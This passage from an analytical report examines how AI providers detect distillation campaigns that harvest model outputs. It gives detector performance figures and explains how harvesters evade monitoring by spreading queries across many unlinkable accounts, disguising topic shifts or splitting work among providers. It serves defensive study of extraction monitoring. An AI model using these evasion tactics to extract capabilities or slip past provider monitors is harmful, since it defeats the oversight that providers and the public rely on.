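The provider also has to decide whom to compare a suspect with, and the useful comparison is with other heavy users in the same specialty. A company that uses a model to label 10,000 papers on antibodies sends queries that look nothing like those of an average user, who wants help with emails and recipes, but that shows only that the company is not an average user. Suppose that each of a harvester's exchanges provides 0.01 nats of evidence when the alternative is an average user, but only 0.0005 when the alternative is a heavy specialist.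 Over 10,000 exchanges, the comparison with specialists provides 5 nats, which multiplies the odds that the suspect is a harvester by about 148. If honest specialists outnumber harvesters a thousand to one, those odds are still only about 1 to 7.

Khilar makes the same point about groups. Honest users often act alike, for example when hundreds of students ask about the same homework or a company's scripts send one template from several accounts. A monitor that searches for coordinated groups will therefore always find some. It can detect a campaign only if the campaign stands out more than the most distinctive honest group that week.

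The choice of comparison makes a large difference in experiments. Liu and colleagues' detector tests 1,500 queries at a time against past legitimate traffic. It flagged every batch that consisted entirely of extraction queries and only 0.3 percent of legitimate batches. It caught 93.7 percent of batches when an attacker sent a tenth of the queries, and 59 percent when an attacker sent a twentieth. But the legitimate batches came from the same pool of queries as the comparison traffic, so the test included no honest customer with unusual interests. Khilar ran this kind of test on whole weeks of real chatbot traffic. It raised false alarms in 11.6 percent of weeks, against a target of 1 percent, and caught a simulated campaign to harvest math answers in 60 percent of weeks.

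Khilar then built a monitor for campaigns spread over many accounts. It summarizes the topics each account asks about, compares them with the previous four weeks of traffic, and looks for accounts whose topics have shifted in the same direction. Khilar used data from WildChat, treating each network address as an account, and planted simulated campaigns of 50 accounts, each no busier than an ordinary account.

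Khilar designed the monitor on earlier weeks, then tested it once on 17 later weeks. Its three main detectors caught undisguised campaigns in 86 to 100 percent of those later weeks and raised false alarms in about 2 percent. On the earlier weeks, methods that examined each account alone had caught almost nothing. When the campaigns were disguised, only one of the three detectors still worked, catching them 50 to 96 percent of the time depending on the setup.

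These results probably overstate how well the method works, because the campaign's accounts made up 14 to 50 percent of all the accounts observed. A campaign with 50 accounts among 100,000 would make up 0.05 percent, and Khilar found no detector that was both accurate and sensitive when the share was 2.5 percent or less. WildChat also contains consumer chat, while the large campaigns have mostly involved heavy automated use.

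The monitor also failed to tell a harvester from an honest tester. Khilar simulated a customer that evaluates a model by sending it a standard set of school math problems from ten accounts. The detector that worked best against disguised harvesting flagged this customer as reliably as it flagged undisguised harvesting. Khilar concludes that the monitor detects a coordinated change of topic rather than extraction.

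### Which queries belong together

Ten thousand harvested exchanges at 0.01 nats each carry 100 nats of evidence in total, far more than a provider needs to identify the harvester. If the harvester spreads them over 1,000 accounts that the provider can't connect, each account has 10 exchanges and 0.1 nats. The odds that a given account is harvesting then rise only from 1:999 to 1:904. The provider has the same texts in both cases but no longer knows that they belong together.

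The campaigns of 2026 differed widely in the number of exchanges per account. According to Khilar, who draws on Anthropic's September report, the largest campaign spread 151 million exchanges over more than 3,500 accounts, or roughly 43,000 per account. Moonshot's relay averaged about 56 per account over its ten days. At 0.01 nats of evidence per exchange, a typical account in the largest campaign would provide about 430 nats. A typical relay account would provide about half a nat, or less if relayed questions differ from direct ones by less than 0.01 nats each.

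Judging a collection therefore requires deciding which exchanges belong to it, which can sometimes be done by comparing texts across accounts but not from the content of a single exchange. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI says it disrupted large-scale effort to copy its AI model capabilities*, OpenAI started from the July requests for hidden reasoning and found related prompt patterns across a cluster of more than 15,000 users. Similarly, all the accounts in the largest campaign that Anthropic reported used one fixed prompt.

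Such links depend on the harvester repeating something recognizable. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* concerns requests for hidden reasoning, which tend to share a form, but ordinary questions copied from thousands of real users have no common template. A shared pattern can also show that accounts use the same method, but not that they contribute to the same collection. In the July case, OpenAI attributed a core cluster to people associated with Moonshot but said it was unclear whether a single actor was behind all the activity.

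If harvesters repeat nothing across their queries, the queries have to be linked by other means. Identity checks can show that the same person or company is behind several accounts. Usage patterns can also connect accounts, as when Anthropic noticed synchronized traffic and coordinated timing across DeepSeek's accounts.

Text and linkage work better together than either does alone. When Khilar gave the monitor 30 percent of a campaign's accounts, it recovered 96 to 100 percent of the campaign by comparing the topics of the remaining accounts. Those figures are optimistic because Khilar set the thresholds with hindsight and assumed the campaign's size was known. Still, a provider that has identified some of the accounts through payment records could use the text to search for the others, which is much easier than searching with no known accounts.

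Linking unrelated exchanges also causes errors. Suppose a provider groups 10,000 harvested exchanges with 10,000 legitimate ones from a university on the same network. Each legitimate exchange contributes about −0.01 nats on average, so the total is roughly zero and the provider misses the harvester. A test designed for mixed traffic, such as the one by Liu and colleagues, would be less affected. If the harvested exchanges outweigh the legitimate ones, the provider may penalize the whole university.

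A harvester can also split its queries among several providers, so that none of them holds the whole collection. If it divides the 1,150 exchanges equally among four companies, each has about 2.9 nats of evidence and odds of harvesting of about 1 to 56, although the combined evidence would give odds of 99 to 1. The companies could in principle add their totals without showing each other any customer's text, since each total is a single number. They would still have to determine that the four accounts belong to the same harvester.

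Some of this cooperation already exists, as in Anthropic's attribution of the February campaigns. Asianet Newsable reports that OpenAI shares indicators of compromise (technical traces of an attack, such as network addresses) with other model providers. The US agencies' September advisory recommends that providers share intelligence with each other, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*.

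### What a developer should measure

Developers often support their safety claims with the share of harmful requests that their safeguards block. That figure is useful for judging how well the safeguards stop someone who wants one forbidden answer. It doesn't measure how well they stop harvesting, because it counts only harmful requests, and a harvest can contain almost none. A harvester who asks only for permitted answers gets the same amount of material from a company that blocks 99.9 percent of harmful requests as from one that blocks 90 percent.

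A better test is to train a student model on permitted answers and measure what it can do afterwards, as Kaunismaa and colleagues did for hazardous chemistry. They also compared the gain with baselines that used only the weak model or the internet, to check whether the stronger model was needed. Without such baselines, a developer could blame its model's answers for progress the student would have made anyway.

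To measure how much a campaign gains before a monitor catches it, Khilar trained a small student model on the answers that each simulated campaign would have collected and tested it on school math. The student scored 3.5 percent at the start and gained 7.5 points from 1,000 queries, 10.4 from 3,000 and 15.9 from 10,000. The monitor typically caught an undisguised campaign in its first week, after about 1,640 queries, when the student had already gained 8.8 points. Under a stricter rule that keeps the chance of ever raising a false alarm at 1 percent, one of the detectors took three weeks, and by then the student had gained 12.7 points. Closing the accounts at that point stops further collection, but the campaign keeps the answers it already has.

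In the same experiment, every campaign that escaped all the detectors gave the student at most 42 percent of the gain from an undisguised campaign of the same size. A provider could report this reduction as a benefit of monitoring even when the monitoring catches nobody. The evidence is thin, though, because Khilar used one very small student and one subject, took the answers from existing data sets instead of a live teacher, and based the comparison on differences of 4 to 18 problems out of 400. A company that relays its customers' questions would avoid this reduction because it has no need to disguise them.

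The result depends on the student. Another small model in Khilar's tests, which already had the skill, gained 9.8 points from 100 math prompts and nothing more from 900. It had mostly learned the answer format the test expected. A developer who tested only that student would conclude that limits on volume are pointless, and one who tested only the weaker student might miss how quickly a more capable model improves. A credible test would use several students, including the best model that anyone can download.

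With such measurements, a developer could make claims about harvesting. For example, it could state that a given student model gains at most 5 points on a given test of dangerous ability after training on 100,000 permitted answers, and that its monitoring usually stops a single collector before they gather that many. Readers could then challenge either part by proposing a better student or a collector who escapes the monitoring for longer. They can't challenge a block rate this way because it doesn't measure how much a collector can gather.

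OpenAI has come close to publishing this measurement, but the study in its November post measured only what exact reasoning traces add. The part of the post on progress has two headings, one on resistance to reasoning extraction and one on detecting campaigns, and neither covers what a student model can do.

OpenAI's study appeared in a company post and the chemistry result in a research paper, but developers make their formal commitments in other documents. A system card describes the tests behind a particular release, a safety framework sets the thresholds at which a developer adds safeguards, and a safety case is an argument that a system is safe enough to use. A reader can check whether one of these documents covers harvesting by looking for a named student model, the number of permitted answers it trained on, and its scores before and after that training. A refusal rate, a count of closed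 accounts or a test of the released model would not show that the document covers harvesting.

### Objections to judging collections

A provider that judges collections has to store its customers' queries, link them and analyze them together. A year of a laboratory's questions might reveal a drug candidate or an unpublished result even if no single question does. The provider would then be assembling its own mosaic from the work of people who have done nothing wrong. Khilar adds that pooling everyone's queries into one statistic can open side channels, which might let an outsider learn something about other people's queries from how the system reacts.

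A provider could reduce the exposure by storing only a running total of evidence for each account and deleting the texts. However, it could not recalculate the total after improving its detector, and a customer who disputed the result would have no stored texts to cite. The provider would also still have a record of the links between accounts. For a researcher who works on a sensitive subject, a record of which colleagues use the same model may be as private as the questions.

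There is no principled way to limit the size of a collection either. Adding up evidence estimates how likely it is that someone is harvesting, but not when the harvest becomes harmful. In Khilar's experiment, the student's score rose steadily with the number of queries, with no jump that could serve as a limit. Kerr asked the same question, how much is enough, about police surveillance. A provider can still choose a practical limit by weighing the harm to honest customers against the benefit of stopping a harvester, but it should present that limit as a choice rather than a measured threshold of harm.

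Most of the mistakes would affect legitimate bulk users, such as companies that label documents, researchers who test models on thousands of questions, and developers who use a strong model to grade another model's output. The Frontier Model Forum notes that researchers increasingly use language models for grading, while harvesters use the same kind of request to extract the model's reasoning about quality. It warns against impeding legitimate research and development, although its members are the companies that would set the limits.

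According to eSecurity Planet, the US agencies recommend targeted changes to responses when a provider suspects malicious distillation, so the penalty need not be a ban. If the provider is wrong and doesn't tell the customer, the changes may be worse than a refusal. For example, a hospital comparing models for summarizing patient records could choose the wrong one because the answers it tested had been changed.

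Sharing indicators between companies can also spread errors. If one provider mistakes a research group for a harvester, the group might lose access to several models at once, without knowing which company flagged it or how to contest the decision.

Khilar considers a more active test, in which the provider slows down a suspicious group of accounts at random times and checks whether their work moves to other accounts. In simulations, the test caught every campaign that shifted its work, but it also flagged an honest team with automatic backup accounts 82 to 98 percent of the time. The test took twelve weeks, during which any honest customers in the group received worse service.

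Khilar therefore recommends that people review an alarm before the provider acts on it. A review harms an honest customer much less than a ban or an altered answer, but it usually means an employee reads the customer's queries.
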